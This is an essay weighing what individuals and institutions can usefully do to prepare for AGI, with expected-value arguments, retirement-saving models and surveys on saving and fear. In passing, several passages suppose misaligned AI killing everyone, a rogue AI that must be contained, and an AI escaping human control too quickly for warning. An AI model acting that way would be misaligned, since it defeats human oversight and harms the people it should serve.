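# Preparing for AGI: what individuals can usefully do, when they overprepare, and what only institutions can do

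## What preparing for AGI means, and what overpreparing would be

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does nearly all cognitive work at least as well as educated people do. Nobody has built it, but many researchers expect it within years, and some people have begun to prepare by saving more or no longer saving, choosing different degrees, learning different skills, or storing food and respirators. Individual preparation is what a person or household does to improve their own prospects. Institutional preparation is what governments, companies, schools and utilities do to protect many people at once. Overpreparing means giving up more money, time, opportunity or peace of mind than the preparation is worth across all the futures one thinks possible.

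Definitions of AGI differ. In *Eleven Practical Ways to Prepare for AGI*, John-Clark Levin (2026) defines it as AI that matches educated humans on every measurable cognitive task, whether or not it is conscious. LEAP, an expert panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, sets the bar at AI that outperforms the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human cost. The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026* includes the forecast "AGI 2027" but doesn't define AGI, and Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that this makes the forecast hard to grade a year later. The exact definition matters less to a household than to a forecaster, because a clerk can lose a job to software well short of AGI, and a cyberattack that cuts off the water doesn't require general intelligence. A definition is mostly useful for stopping two people from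 agreeing on a date when they mean different events.

AI already far outperforms educated people at some tasks. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #196* (2026), Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, with a proof that a computer can check line by line. Yet in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who expects superintelligence (AI far beyond any human) by 2030, thinks it "totally wrong" that a system like GPT-6 could take over all white-collar work, because current models lack basic abilities to learn. Forecasts differ by decades. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano, head of the Alignment Research Center, gives a one-in-three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down. In Patel's *AI researchers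 debate what we should do next* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo gives a chance above 50%, and Ege Erdil around 20%, that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI speeds up its own improvement, will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, and the LEAP panel's median for AGI is 2050.

The panel answered in April and May 2026, before the autumn's run of proofs, and there is some reason to lean towards earlier dates than it gave. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored the forecasts of the previous 18 months. Superforecasters, the people with the best record at predicting geopolitical events, had underestimated progress most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and so did Todd. Company leaders had mostly been a little too optimistic.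 These forecasts were about near-term capabilities, though, so their errors do not settle when models will be able to do everything.

A timeline, a person's estimate of when AGI will arrive, is therefore most useful as a set of probabilities over dates. Levin puts the chance of AGI at more than 50% before 2030 and more than 80% before 2037. Even someone who accepts those odds has up to a 20% chance of living in a world where AGI comes later or never, and has to be able to live in that world too.

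### Expected benefit against cost

Whether a step is worth taking depends on what it does in each scenario, a scenario being one possible course of events together with its probability. Multiply the probability of each scenario by the benefit the step would bring there, and add up the results. The step is worth taking if the total exceeds its cost:

$$\sum_i p_i \, b_i > c$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of scenario $i$, $b_i$ the benefit in it, and $c$ the cost.

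Suppose a household can spend £300 on something that would be worth £5,000 to it in a disruption and nothing otherwise. If the chance of the disruption is 10%, the expected benefit is 0.10 × £5,000 = £500, so the household should buy it. At 5%, the expected benefit is only £250, so it should keep its money. The break-even probability is 6%, which is the cost divided by the benefit. This figure is often the easiest way to use the test, because the household only has to judge whether the probability is above or below 6%.

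The calculation should count the hours of research, the options a person gives up and the sleep they lose, as well as the money they spend. The £5,000 is what the help would be worth in that predicament, which can be many times what the goods normally cost.

Each further step also has to be worth its own cost. Suppose the household at 10% considers spending a second £300, which would add only £1,500 of benefit in the disruption. The two purchases together cost £600 and bring an expected benefit of £650, so they look worthwhile as a package, but the second brings only £150 for its £300. People often overprepare this way, by starting sensibly and not stopping. Whether a household used what it bought is poor evidence of whether it overprepared, because nine in ten of the households that rightly buy at 10% will never use what they bought.

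Forecasts of AGI affect this calculation only indirectly, through the probability of the disruption. Suppose two people hold Kokotajlo's and Erdil's odds, roughly 50% and 20%, and both think an intelligence explosion would have a one-in-five chance of causing the disruption (a figure chosen only for illustration). Their probabilities of disruption are then 10% and 4%. Since the purchase is worthwhile only above 6%, the first person should buy and the second should not. If there is also a 3% chance that a storm or an ordinary equipment failure causes the same disruption over the same years, the probabilities rise to about 13% and 7%, and both people should buy despite their disagreement about AGI.

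### Robust steps, reversible steps and waiting

A robust step is a preparation worth having in most scenarios, including the one in which AGI does not come soon. Much of the advice to people worried about AI is about finding such steps. In *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*, Mowshowitz (2023) considered whether there are any "no regrets" moves, comparable to stocking up on canned goods, and replied, "Not that you shouldn't have done anyway." That is slightly overstated, since a higher chance of trouble can justify a step that was not quite worthwhile before, but it is a good check on enthusiasm. A commenter on Levin's guide who doubted most of its premises still thought its eleven suggestions harmless in any context, except those on medicine and the environment.

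Some worthwhile preparations are not robust, so it matters whether a person can undo them. A step is reversible if a person can easily undo it when the forecast changes. An evening course is reversible, but selling the house to move near a data centre is much less so. On house buying, Mowshowitz suggests asking how hard it would be, psychologically, to undo the purchase, and observes that a mistake is hard to admit when the consequences of admitting it seem too dire. So besides costing money, an irreversible step gives the person a reason to go on believing the forecast.

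Reversibility is valuable because forecasts improve, and for the same reason it is sometimes better to wait. Suppose the 10% risk facing the household with the £300 purchase is an average of two equally likely possibilities, 18% and 2%, and the household will learn in a year which is right. Buying now gains £500 − £300 = £200 on average. If the household waits, it buys only if the risk turns out to be 18%. Half the time it pays £300 for £900 worth of expected protection, and half the time it pays nothing, so the average gain is £300, which is £100 more than from buying now.

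That holds only if the trouble does not arrive during the year. If a third of the danger falls within that year, waiting yields roughly £150 and the household should buy at once. The price may also change, or the shops may sell out, as with respirators, which everyone wants in the same week of a severe pandemic.

On the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Reasoning, Robots, and How to Prepare for AGI (with Benjamin Todd)*, published in August 2025, Todd said the next three years or so would bring news worth waiting for, because they would largely show whether AI progress was going to accelerate or slow. He argued that progress comes from rapidly growing amounts of computing power and research labour, and that companies will struggle to sustain that growth somewhere between 2028 and 2032. By then, training runs would cost over $100 billion, AI chips would take up nearly all the leading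 production lines, and data centres would need a large share of American electricity. Unless AI has begun to accelerate its own development by that time, progress will probably slow, though he allowed that new ideas could break the pattern. He later found that he had expected progress to be too slow, which suggests that anyone waiting for a clear signal may have less time than his original schedule implied.

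A person who waits needs to be able to act on the news when it comes, and the COVID-19 pandemic is a discouraging precedent. Gus Docker, the podcast's host, learned of the virus somewhat earlier than most people but felt unable to act on it. Todd did leave London for the countryside in time, but thought that his organisation, the careers adviser 80,000 Hours, would have been much more useful if it had published its pandemic material a week sooner. *How to Draft a Low-Cost AGI-Proof Plan*, a post on the blog The Algorithmic Bridge, recommends writing a plan now and otherwise living as before, since changing everything in response to an uncertain prediction is a terrible idea. The plan takes an afternoon to write and is most useful if it names the event that would trigger it, because people in a crisis are bad at deciding that it has begun.

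### The argument from two extremes

*When Is It Worth Personally Preparing for AI Disasters?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that personal preparation matters only in a "messy middle" of outcomes, where things go badly wrong but a prepared person still fares better. If misaligned AI, meaning AI with aims its makers did not intend, kills everyone, no preparation helps, not even a luxurious bunker. If life goes on much as it does now, there was no need to prepare. The possible middle cases it lists include an AI-assisted pandemic far worse than COVID-19, cyberattacks on infrastructure, a rogue AI that people eventually contain, large riots and international conflict. The post recommends steps that are cheap, widely useful and don't depend on exactly what happens. It suggests spending perhaps a week and a few hundred pounds on them, then getting back to helping prevent the disaster.

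In a gloomier version of this argument, the outcome is either death or abundance, and nothing a person does makes any difference. On the Future of Life Institute podcast, Todd conceded that this might be true and suggested preparing for the remaining cases. The calculation above shows why he is right. A scenario in which a step changes nothing adds zero to the expected benefit. It leaves less probability for other scenarios, but it does not cancel the benefit in them. Someone who is 90% sure of being powerless, and expects the disruption in the other 10%, still gets an expected benefit of £500 from a step that costs £300. Todd would ignore the powerless scenarios unless they make up something like 99% of the probability, but the threshold depends on the price of the step. The £300 step stops being worthwhile once those scenarios exceed 94%, while a £20 step with the same benefit would still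 be worthwhile at 99%, where its expected benefit is £50.

The Forum post's argument fails where it claims that there is "no point in preparing" for an ordinary future. Its own checklist includes unique passwords, two-factor authentication and backups, which already protect people against fraud and failing hard drives. Two weeks' worth of food is useful in a flood. These steps are worth taking even in an ordinary future, as the post's rule to prefer widely useful measures partly implies.

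Some steps are also worth taking for a good AGI future, and a few are more valuable there than in any other. Levin gives the example of a 35-year-old motorcyclist, who risks losing about 45 more years of life in a crash. If AGI leads to medicine that greatly extends healthy life, the same crash would take away several times as many years, so giving up the motorcycle becomes more valuable. The point applies beyond motorcycles, since accidents, suicide and homicide make up about 58% of the risk of death for Americans aged 15 to 44. Levin also recommends putting time into friendships and a wide circle of acquaintances. He expects the work that best resists automation to depend on being known and trusted, and thinks that people with a strong community will enjoy abundance more if nobody has to work. Some benefits come early enough to be worthwhile even if extinction follows, such as a year of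 Sundays spent with a grandmother.

The argument holds only for single-purpose equipment, meaning things that are useful only in a disaster. A respirator comes close, although it is also useful for wildfire smoke and sanding floors. Whether such equipment is worth having depends on the probability of the messy middle.

People can also misuse the argument by ignoring the normal world, where overpreparing does most of its damage. They can leave out a scenario only if the step they are considering changes nothing in it, for better or worse. Dropping out of a degree changes the ordinary future a great deal. Mowshowitz argues that there are few good ways to sacrifice a lot in the normal case and get much in return in the unusual ones, and that such trades quickly get worse the further one takes them.

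### Protection that no household can buy

Household purchases are worth nothing in the extinction scenario, while preventing extinction would be worth more than everything else combined. Only those who build, regulate or secure the dangerous systems can prevent it. Much of the protection needed in the messy middle also has to come from such groups, though the stakes are lower. A food store protects only its owner, whereas a secure power grid protects everyone connected to it, including people who paid nothing, so each person is tempted to let others pay. Economists call this kind of protection a public good and the temptation free riding.

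In a hypothetical town of 10,000 households, each household faces a 10% chance of a long power failure that would cost it £5,000. The utility can halve that chance by strengthening the grid for £1 million. Each household would pay £100 to reduce its expected loss by £250, so they might all vote for it. But a household that voluntarily pays £100 funds only one ten-thousandth of the work. That reduces the town's total expected loss by £250, but the household's own by only 2.5p. If the other households pay and this one doesn't, it still gets almost the full £250 benefit. Each household is therefore better off not paying, whatever the others do, and the grid stays weak.

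Compulsory charges solve the problem of funding shared protection when someone has the power to impose them, through taxes, regulation or electricity bills. When no one has that power, people get less protection than they would willingly pay for. This makes pandemic detection and the safe development of AI hard, because their benefits cross borders and there is no world government to charge everyone who benefits. Solving the technical problem of making AI do what people intend would not be enough either. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, argues that society must also prepare for a range of other disorienting developments, and cannot always leave them to future AI systems.

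Public protection also changes which preparations make sense at home. If the town strengthens its grid, the risk to each household falls from 10% to 5%, and the £300 purchase from the earlier example is no longer worth the money. Some of what looks like prudent self-reliance is a response to an institution that has not done its job. A household may be right to respond that way, but the total expense is high. If 10,000 households spent £300 each, they would spend £3 million, three times the cost of strengthening the grid.

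### The advice guides

Most of the advice in circulation is nevertheless for individuals. Todd published *How can an ordinary person prepare for AGI?* in December 2024 and discussed its recommendations on the Future of Life Institute podcast in 2025. It recommends getting to know people who follow AI closely, saving more, learning skills either very close to AI or very far from it, considering citizenship of a country that will have AI wealth to share, and building habits that make turbulent years bearable. Levin's 2026 guide is more domestic, with eleven points that range from keeping irreplaceable files on offline drives to seeing more of elderly relatives and growing in virtue.

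Todd and Levin both take the possibility of AGI within about a decade seriously enough to change their behaviour, and both value health and human relationships. Both would also put off what AI will later do better or more cheaply, and do now what can't wait. Todd wrote about AI first and left effective altruism for later, since he could still write about it if AGI turned out to be far away. Levin would postpone costly personal sacrifices for the environment, arguing that a dollar's worth of sacrifice will achieve more once better tools exist.

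Both guides are based on forecasts rather than on evidence that people who followed such advice did better, and their advice conflicts where the forecasts do. Levin thinks the future will probably go either very well or very badly, and that savings would lose much of their value in either case, so he tells younger people to spend more now. Todd tells people to save because AGI might arrive and money might still buy things, perhaps including things nobody can buy today, or AGI might not come soon and people would need their pensions.

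## Giving up saving for retirement

Saving for retirement depends on a forecast more than most household decisions do, because a worker gives up spending now to spend decades later. Two well-known people see no point in saving, based on opposite forecasts about AI. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI behave as intended, doesn't save because he expects AI to kill everyone. Elon Musk, chief executive of Tesla and SpaceX, tells other people not to save because he expects AI to make everyone rich.

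### Soares and Musk

Soares still has a 401(k), the usual American workplace retirement account, from his years as an engineer at Google. Employees fund these accounts from their wages, and employers often add to them. *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026) reports that a podcast host asked Soares whether humanity had less than an even chance of lasting ten years, and he answered, "More than 50% that we don't have a decade at this point". He compares his confidence to knowing that Magnus Carlsen will win a chess game without knowing which piece will deliver checkmate. But he doesn't think extinction is inevitable, and his career is devoted to trying to prevent it.

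If Soares and others succeed, he will grow old and need something to live on. He will have the old Google account and Social Security, the American state pension. Social Security pays the average retiree $2,095 a month, according to Tiarsmith's *Former Google Engineer Says He Stopped Saving For Retirement* (2026). Someone who saved $10,000 a year for ten years and earned 5% a year above inflation would have about $126,000. After another 20 years at the same return, with no further contributions, that would grow to about $334,000. Tiarsmith also counts the employer contributions that a person loses by not paying in. The world's survival so far doesn't show that Soares was wrong to stop saving, but he has already borne the cost of those ten years.

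Soares was describing his own choice, whereas Musk was giving advice. On a podcast in January 2026, Musk said, "Don't worry about squirreling money away for retirement in 10 or 20 years" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant*). He predicted that AI would surpass the combined intelligence of all humans by 2030 and that everyone would eventually receive a "universal 'you can have whatever you want' income". He thought that within five years even people without savings would get better medical care than is available now. He admitted to being more optimistic than most.

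The two forecasts lead to the same decision because an extra dollar of savings is worth nothing to a dead person and almost nothing to someone who can already have anything. The economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish worked out that if many people expected either outcome soon, they would save less and borrow more, which would push up real interest rates (interest rates after inflation). When the economists first wrote about this in 2023, real rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low, so either investors expected transformative AI to take decades or they were badly underestimating it.

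Interest rates can rise whether people are saving less or more, though. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) finds that rates rise in its model even though people save much more, which they do because they expect their wealth to determine how much AI labour they will later control.

Musk's advice also depends on the new wealth reaching people who have neither wages nor capital. Somebody would have to collect the money and pay it out, which no household can arrange for itself. A commenter on Levin's guide pointed out that countries without large AI companies would have less to tax and could probably afford only a lower basic income. Levin and the commenter also agreed that land and housing could stay expensive when most other things became cheap, which would keep housing costs high for retirees who rent.

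Many people could also lose their wages before the abundance arrives. Musk has said that work will become optional in 10 to 20 years, but he expects AI to take white-collar jobs first. Many Americans have little saved for such a gap. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites a Federal Reserve survey in which only 55% of adults had set aside three months' expenses, and fewer than half could cover a bill of $2,000 or more from savings.

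Allison Schrager answered Musk in a Bloomberg column, republished by Advisor Perspectives, arguing that people should save for retirement in each of three scenarios. If AI resembles railways or electricity, she argues, markets will rise, but not enough to make up for how little Americans save. If it speeds up innovation itself and cures cancer, people will live longer and need money for more years, while human carers will probably become more expensive. If it disappoints, share prices may fall for years just as the government runs short of money for pensions.

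Her best case is much more modest than Musk's, so she hasn't shown that savings would be useful in his scenario. Her case against his advice still holds, because saving makes sense as long as her three scenarios are reasonably likely. She is less convincing when she says that extinction should not dictate anyone's retirement strategy. That is true for people who think extinction is very unlikely, but someone who puts the chance at 50% has good reason to save less, though how much less takes some working out.

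### Levin's trip to Italy

Levin makes a milder case for spending in *Eleven Practical Ways to Prepare for AGI*. His example is a family that puts off a trip to Italy to save money. He argues that if AGI goes well, the family will be so much better off by 2040 that the savings will add little to their lives, and if it goes badly, they may be dead. He tells readers not to max out their credit cards, and in the comments he endorses keeping an emergency fund. But he concludes that people in their thirties or younger will usually do better to spend a dollar earned today than to keep it until after 2050.

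A commenter called Eli objected that the future may have far better things to buy, and that investments may grow enormously if money survives the arrival of superintelligence. He would rather have $1 million in 2040 than $1,000 today, and he could imagine $1,000 becoming a trillion by 2050. Those gains would take annual returns of about 64% and 137%, respectively. Eli also saved because there was little he wanted to buy in 2026 except free time, and every dollar he invested brought him closer to being able to stop working.

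Levin replied that most people have no investment with an expected return anywhere near that. He also doubted that the money would be much use. He expects that as goods become abundant, time will become the main constraint, as it already is for billionaires, and that laws will limit private ownership of things that stay scarce, such as Old Master paintings. He added that he was thinking only of people in their twenties and thirties who are saving for a retirement in a world roughly like that of 2026.

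Eli agreed about those people, but thought the amount a person has invested when growth takes off might still determine their share of the cosmos for millions of years. Levin answered that his estimate of returns allowed for catastrophes and for governments that redistribute wealth, and that having $107,500 invested instead of $100,000 was very unlikely to affect anyone's share. For the difference to matter, the world would have to be unequal enough to shut out billions of people permanently, but not so unequal that the very richest could dispossess small shareholders.

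The two argued almost entirely about what happens after AGI. But even on Levin's odds, AGI may never arrive, and then a person retiring in 2060 could well need an ordinary pension. His argument supports spending some retirement savings sooner, but not all of them, because the first dollars a person saves for old age pay for food and heating and are worth much more than the last.

In November 2026, Annapurna asked readers of the forum LessWrong whether shorter timelines had led them to stop saving, work less or hurry through their bucket lists (*Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?*). The first two people to reply thought it a bad idea. One argued that people have more reason to save if AI threatens to create a permanent underclass, and that they don't need to rush their bucket lists unless superintelligence would make something on them impossible. The other was being more careful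 with money, and pointed out that someone with an 80% chance of dying within two years still needs a plan for the remaining 20%.

### How much less to save

Under a rule of thumb from the Effective Altruism Forum, savers estimate the chance that transformative AI will not have arrived by the time they plan to retire, and save that percentage of what they would save otherwise. Someone who sees an 80% chance that it will arrive by then would save 20% of the normal amount. The person who proposed the rule suspected that the amount it gives is somewhat too low, and made exceptions for generous employer contributions and for people whose jobs AI may soon take over.

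A simple model can test the rule. A person lives for two periods of equal length, earns money only in the first and lives on savings in the second. Their benefit from spending is logarithmic, which means that doubling their spending always makes them better off by the same amount, whether they start poor or rich. They care equally about both periods, and savings earn no interest. With probability $q$, savings turn out to be useless, because the person is dead or because everything is free. If they save a share $s$ of their income, the part of their expected benefit that depends on the choice is

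$$\ln(1-s) + (1-q)\ln(s)$$

The best share is the one at which the last dollar saved does as much good in expectation as it would have done if spent at once. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\frac{1}{1-s} = \frac{1-q}{s}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad s = \frac{1-q}{2-q}$$

If there is no risk that savings will be useless, the person saves 50% of their income and spends equally in both periods. If that risk, $q$, is 0.5, they should save 33%, and if it is 0.8, they should save 17%. The rule of thumb gives 25% and 10%, so it cuts saving too much.

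The rule leaves people saving too little because having hardly any savings is very bad if savings still matter. Suppose someone earns $100, thinks there is a 50% chance they will need to pay for their retirement ($q$ = 0.5), and follows the rule. They spend $75 while working and leave $25 for retirement. If benefit is logarithmic, an extra dollar is worth one divided by what the person already spends. Saving another dollar therefore reduces their benefit now by 1/75. It adds 1/25 in retirement if they need the money, or 1/50 on average. They gain by saving more until they have set aside about $33.

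In this model, following the rule is only as bad for the person as a 2% cut in spending in both periods, whether $q$ is 0.5 or 0.8. If someone believes $q$ is 0.8 but goes on saving half their income, the loss by their own estimate is equivalent to a cut of more than 20%. A person who holds Soares's views should save less than other people. But saving nothing is best only if $q$ is exactly 1, because the model's logarithmic benefit makes life with no money infinitely bad.

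Few people save half their income, since working life is usually longer than retirement and investments grow. For someone who would normally save 15%, the logarithmic model comes much closer to the rule of thumb. The result then depends largely on how much worse poverty is than a logarithm implies. The last column of this table assumes that the benefit of spending $c$ is $-1/(2c^2)$, so losses hurt a poor person far more than under the logarithmic model.

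| Chance that savings prove useless | Rule of thumb | Best share, logarithmic benefit | Best share if poverty hurts more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| 50% | 7.5% | 8.1% | 12.3% |
| 80% | 3% | 3.4% | 9.4% |

A person who dreads poverty in old age should therefore keep up most of their saving even if catastrophe is quite likely. Someone who minds it less can use the rule of thumb and lose little.

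The rule also assumes that transformative AI would make savings useless, which may be a larger weakness because it might not. People could survive, lose their jobs and receive a meagre public income, in which case they would need savings badly. Suppose the chance of AGI before retirement is 80%, and savings would be useless in three-quarters of the worlds where it arrives. Then $q$ is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, and a person who would normally save half their income should save 29%, not the 10% they would save under the rule. A higher return on savings after AGI is the main argument for holding more capital than usual, but it would leave the 29% unchanged. Each saved dollar would buy more, but the retiree would need it less, and with logarithmic benefit the two effects cancel.

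### Pensions, employers and locked accounts

In the basic model, the retiree has no income except savings. Adding a state pension changes the results considerably. Suppose the pension pays a fifth of what the person earned, as $2,095 a month would for someone earning about $126,000 a year. With this pension and no danger from AI, they should save 40% of their income. At a $q$ of 0.5 they should save 20%, the same as under the rule of thumb. At 0.8 they should save nothing, although the rule still gives 8%. So Soares's decision could be right given his beliefs, if he thinks there is at least an 80% chance that he will never need the money and is content to live on roughly what Social Security pays.

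A state pension is also a way for institutions to prepare for an uncertain future, and it does this fairly well. It supports people who guessed wrong about AI as well as people who never had anything to save. It is weakest in Schrager's disappointing scenario, where tax revenue falls short and shares lose value at the same time.

Employer contributions strengthen the case for saving. Many American employers match what a worker pays into a 401(k), up to a limit. If the employer adds a dollar for every dollar the worker contributes, the person with the pension and a $q$ of 0.8 should save about 8% of their income instead of nothing. Tax relief also favours saving, particularly for people who will pay a lower tax rate in retirement than they do while working.

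Accounts that penalize or restrict early withdrawals are less attractive to someone who expects trouble soon. In the United States, a worker who withdraws money from a 401(k) before age 59½ generally pays a 10% penalty on top of income tax, with some exceptions, and many plans restrict withdrawals by current employees. But a dollar-for-dollar employer match more than covers the penalty. A worker who contributes $100, gets a $100 match and later leaves the job can withdraw the $200, pay a $20 penalty and have $180 before income tax, provided the employer's contribution is theirs to keep by then. Beyond the matched amount, a person worried about losing work in the next few years may do better with an ordinary savings account, where they can withdraw money at any time without a penalty.

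If the forecast gets worse, a person can spend their savings next year, but if it improves, they can't recover money they have already spent or employer contributions they missed. Forecasts of AGI have changed a good deal in a short time. *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines*, a forum post, originally gave a median date of 2027. By February 2026 the median had moved to the end of 2029, and a note from that November moved it back to around the end of 2027. A 30-year-old who stopped saving whenever the date moved closer and resumed whenever it moved away would at least have kept some money, whereas one who stopped for good would have given up three decades of saving because of a forecast that shifted by two years within nine months.

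The flexibility that savings provide is worth less to Soares than to most people. He expects an AI that escaped human control to act quickly, so a saver might get no warning and no chance to spend the money.

Longer lives are a reason to save more. In the basic model, without a pension, a person facing a $q$ of 0.5 should go back to saving the full 50% if retirement lasts twice as long as planned in the worlds where savings matter. AI doesn't have to be general to lengthen lives, since a few good drugs might be enough. *Just a few years into working* (Fore, 2026) reports a TIAA survey in which 47% of Gen Z respondents said that traditional retirement planning doesn't allow enough for longer lives, and 59% feared running out of money before they died.

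### Whether fear of catastrophe lowers saving

Economists have looked for behaviour like Soares's in whole populations, mostly in connection with nuclear war. Slemrod (1986), in *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War*, started from the idea that people who expect a shorter future are less willing to put off spending. He added a measure of the perceived threat of nuclear war to a standard equation for predicting the American private saving rate after the Second World War. One measure was the setting of the "doomsday clock", on which the editors of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* show how near they think the world is to catastrophe, and another was the amount of press coverage of nuclear war. In every test, a greater perceived threat went with a much lower saving rate.

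Slemrod did not regard the tests as conclusive. The editors moved the clock only eleven times between 1947 and 1984, so there were few changes to compare with saving. Inflation, taxes and pensions were also changing, and any of these changes might have coincided with the clock's. The clock also records the judgement of a few editors, which most savers may not have shared.

Russett and Slemrod (1992), in *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*, compared individuals using telephone surveys from April and October 1990, which covered both people's fear of nuclear war and their saving. People who thought war more likely were less likely to be adding to their savings rather than running them down. Their saving had risen less or fallen more, and they planned to save less relative to what they were already saving. These relationships held after the researchers controlled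 for many demographic, economic and psychological characteristics.

This survey evidence is better than a clock setting, but it doesn't establish that fear caused the lower saving. People who are gloomy about war may also be gloomy about their own finances, or more impatient, in ways that a telephone survey measures poorly. Money trouble could also make people gloomier about the world. Researchers cannot randomly assign people to believe in a nuclear war. The closest thing to a direct measurement is an experiment with people who believed the world would end on a particular date, which is discussed with the larger changes people make to their lives.

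Russett et al. (1994), in *Did Americans Expectations of Nuclear-War Reduce Their Savings*, assembled a series of polls on the public's expectations of nuclear war and compared it with saving between 1948 and 1993. For much of that period, though not all of it, Americans saved less when more of them expected war. Gallup found that 52% of Americans at the end of 1983 thought a world war within ten years was at least as likely as not, compared with 29% in 1989. The American personal saving rate fell over those years, although it should have risen as fear declined if fear of war reduces saving. Fear may still have affected saving, but other forces must have outweighed it.

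If fear did lower saving, some of the people who cut back in 1983 reached retirement poorer because they had feared a war that never happened. They weren't necessarily foolish, since in the two-period model, a person who sees a 50% chance that savings will be useless should save a third of their income instead of half. But a world war would not have killed everyone or wiped out every asset, so the chance that their savings would become useless was lower than the chance of war.

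There is much more evidence that AI makes people worry about retirement than that it changes how much they save. In the TIAA survey, 51% of Gen Z thought AI threatened their ability to save for retirement, 11 percentage points above the national figure. In a June survey of 2,032 adults for the financial services company Thrivent (Ipsos, *Thrivent Financial Retirement Expectations Survey*, 2026), nearly half doubted that they would ever be able to retire fully, and younger adults were especially afraid that AI would take jobs and make retirement harder (Cohen, *Younger Americans fear AI's retirement impact, Thrivent finds*, 2026). TIAA and Thrivent both sell retirement products, so they have a commercial interest in such worries. Fearing that you won't be able to save is also quite different from thinking, as Soares and Musk do, that there is no reason to.

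A Federal Reserve Bank of Boston paper, *How Concerns about Artificial Intelligence and Affordability Have Affected Workers' Expectations* (Chapleau, Cooper and Hagler, 2026), comes closer to measuring behaviour. It uses a national survey of about 1,300 household heads, run in December 2024 and again in December 2025, and covers only those who had jobs. Between the two surveys, the share worried about losing their own job to AI rose from 5% to just over 10% (Boston Fed, *Worker survey*, 2026), and the share who expected to save a smaller part of their earnings in the coming year rose from 11% to 21%.

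Workers who feared for their jobs were about 8 percentage points more likely than others to expect a lower saving rate, after the researchers adjusted for income, age, recent saving and other differences. This surprised the researchers, since economists usually expect people to save more when they expect to lose income. The worried workers may already have been short of money, or some may have expected to lose their jobs within the year and live on their savings. The result describes expected saving, not actual saving, and it comes from a small group, probably no more than about 130 worried workers in the 2025 survey.

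The cost of living had a stronger effect. About 41% of workers in 2025 could no longer afford everything they had bought the year before, and 35% of those workers expected to save a smaller share of their earnings, compared with 11% of workers who could still afford the same things. Chapleau and colleagues estimated that lower purchasing power raised the chance of expecting to save less by about twice as much as fear of losing a job to AI did, and that workers with both problems were the most likely to cut back.

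## Saving and investing more before wages fall

Many people who take AGI seriously would tell the worried workers in the Boston Fed survey to save more, not less. They reason that if AI comes to do most paid work, wages will fall and the income will go to the owners of the AI, the data centres and the companies that use them. They therefore think workers should buy some of this capital while they still have wages to invest.

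### How wages could fall

Past automation gives this forecast little support. Barnett (2025) begins *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* with the optimistic view of most economists, who point out that average wages rose over two centuries of automation and mass unemployment never became permanent. One reason is that each machine took over only some tasks, which left people to do the others and often made that work more valuable. But AGI could do nearly all cognitive tasks, and companies could copy it far faster than a population can grow.

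A standard formula for an economy's output shows what might happen then:

$$Y = K^{1/3}L^{2/3}$$

Here $Y$ is output, $K$ is equipment and buildings, and $L$ is the number of workers, human or AI. If employers pay each worker what one more worker would add to output, workers together receive two-thirds of all income. Suppose companies add nine AI workers for every human one, while the amount of equipment stays the same. Output and the return on equipment both rise to 4.6 times their old levels, but wages fall by 54% because each worker has a tenth as much equipment to work with. Workers still earn two-thirds of all income, but nine-tenths of them are AI, whose pay goes to their owners, so human workers receive less than 7% of the total.

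Under the formula, wages would return to their starting level if companies also installed ten times as much equipment. Wages would stay low if companies kept adding AI workers faster than they could add equipment, energy and land. Companies would profit from doing this as long as an extra AI cost less to run than the value of what it produced.

Besides saving more, Todd recommends putting some money into investments that should gain from an AI boom and taking on long-term debt at a fixed interest rate. Such debt can help if interest rates rise. Suppose a family owes $200,000 on a 30-year mortgage at 6% and pays $1,199 a month. If the rate on new mortgages then jumps to 10%, the right to receive those payments is worth only about $137,000. The family's payments stay the same, but a new loan would cost more, and the family can put spare cash into something that pays more than 6%.

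*How to hopefully make money off AGI* (2025), a personal blog post, describes a portfolio of this kind. The blogger holds shares in Microsoft and Google, various other investments, and a fixed-rate mortgage on very good terms. The post also suggests that ordinary index funds, which hold shares in hundreds of companies, might capture most of the gains from AGI anyway, because much of the value will appear in unexpected places and listed companies may buy the private companies that boom.

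### The fear of a permanent underclass

Some people fear that anyone without capital when AI replaces labour will never be able to acquire any. Online, they tell each other how many years remain "to escape the permanent underclass". L Rudolf L's *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* is one of the essays behind the slogan.

L Rudolf L observes that money is surprisingly bad at buying talent. Jeff Bezos founded the rocket company Blue Origin two years before Elon Musk founded SpaceX, and had $4.7 billion at the time, yet SpaceX came to dominate the business. Brilliant people are rare, hard to recognise and often committed to a mission of their own. A brilliant AI has none of these drawbacks, since anyone who can pay for the computing power can run another copy. So money will buy results more easily than ever, while people with talent but no money will lose their main way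 of getting ahead.

He also argues that rulers will have much less reason to care what the population wants once AI does the work and the fighting. Since the industrial revolution, a strong state has needed a prosperous middle class and educated workers, who could strike. He doesn't expect politics to reduce inequality. Citing *The Great Leveler*, a history of inequality, he argues that large reductions have come from total war, revolution, state collapse and plague, and hardly ever from deliberate policy. The best outcome he foresees resembles a richer and more unequal Norway, with AI in place of oil, where everyone lives well but almost nobody can change their position. In a worse one, the descendants of whoever owned capital at the right moment form a hereditary aristocracy.

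Many readers took this as advice to save. L Rudolf L later added a note that by capital he also meant factories and data centres, and that he was mainly worried about humanity's collective position. He does say that the next two to ten years of personal finance matter more than usual. But he would be sad if anyone read the essay and took a job in quantitative finance, because he thinks this is a great time to attempt something ambitious. His argument about governments also weakens the case for saving, because a state that no longer needs its citizens' labour has little reason to protect their investments.

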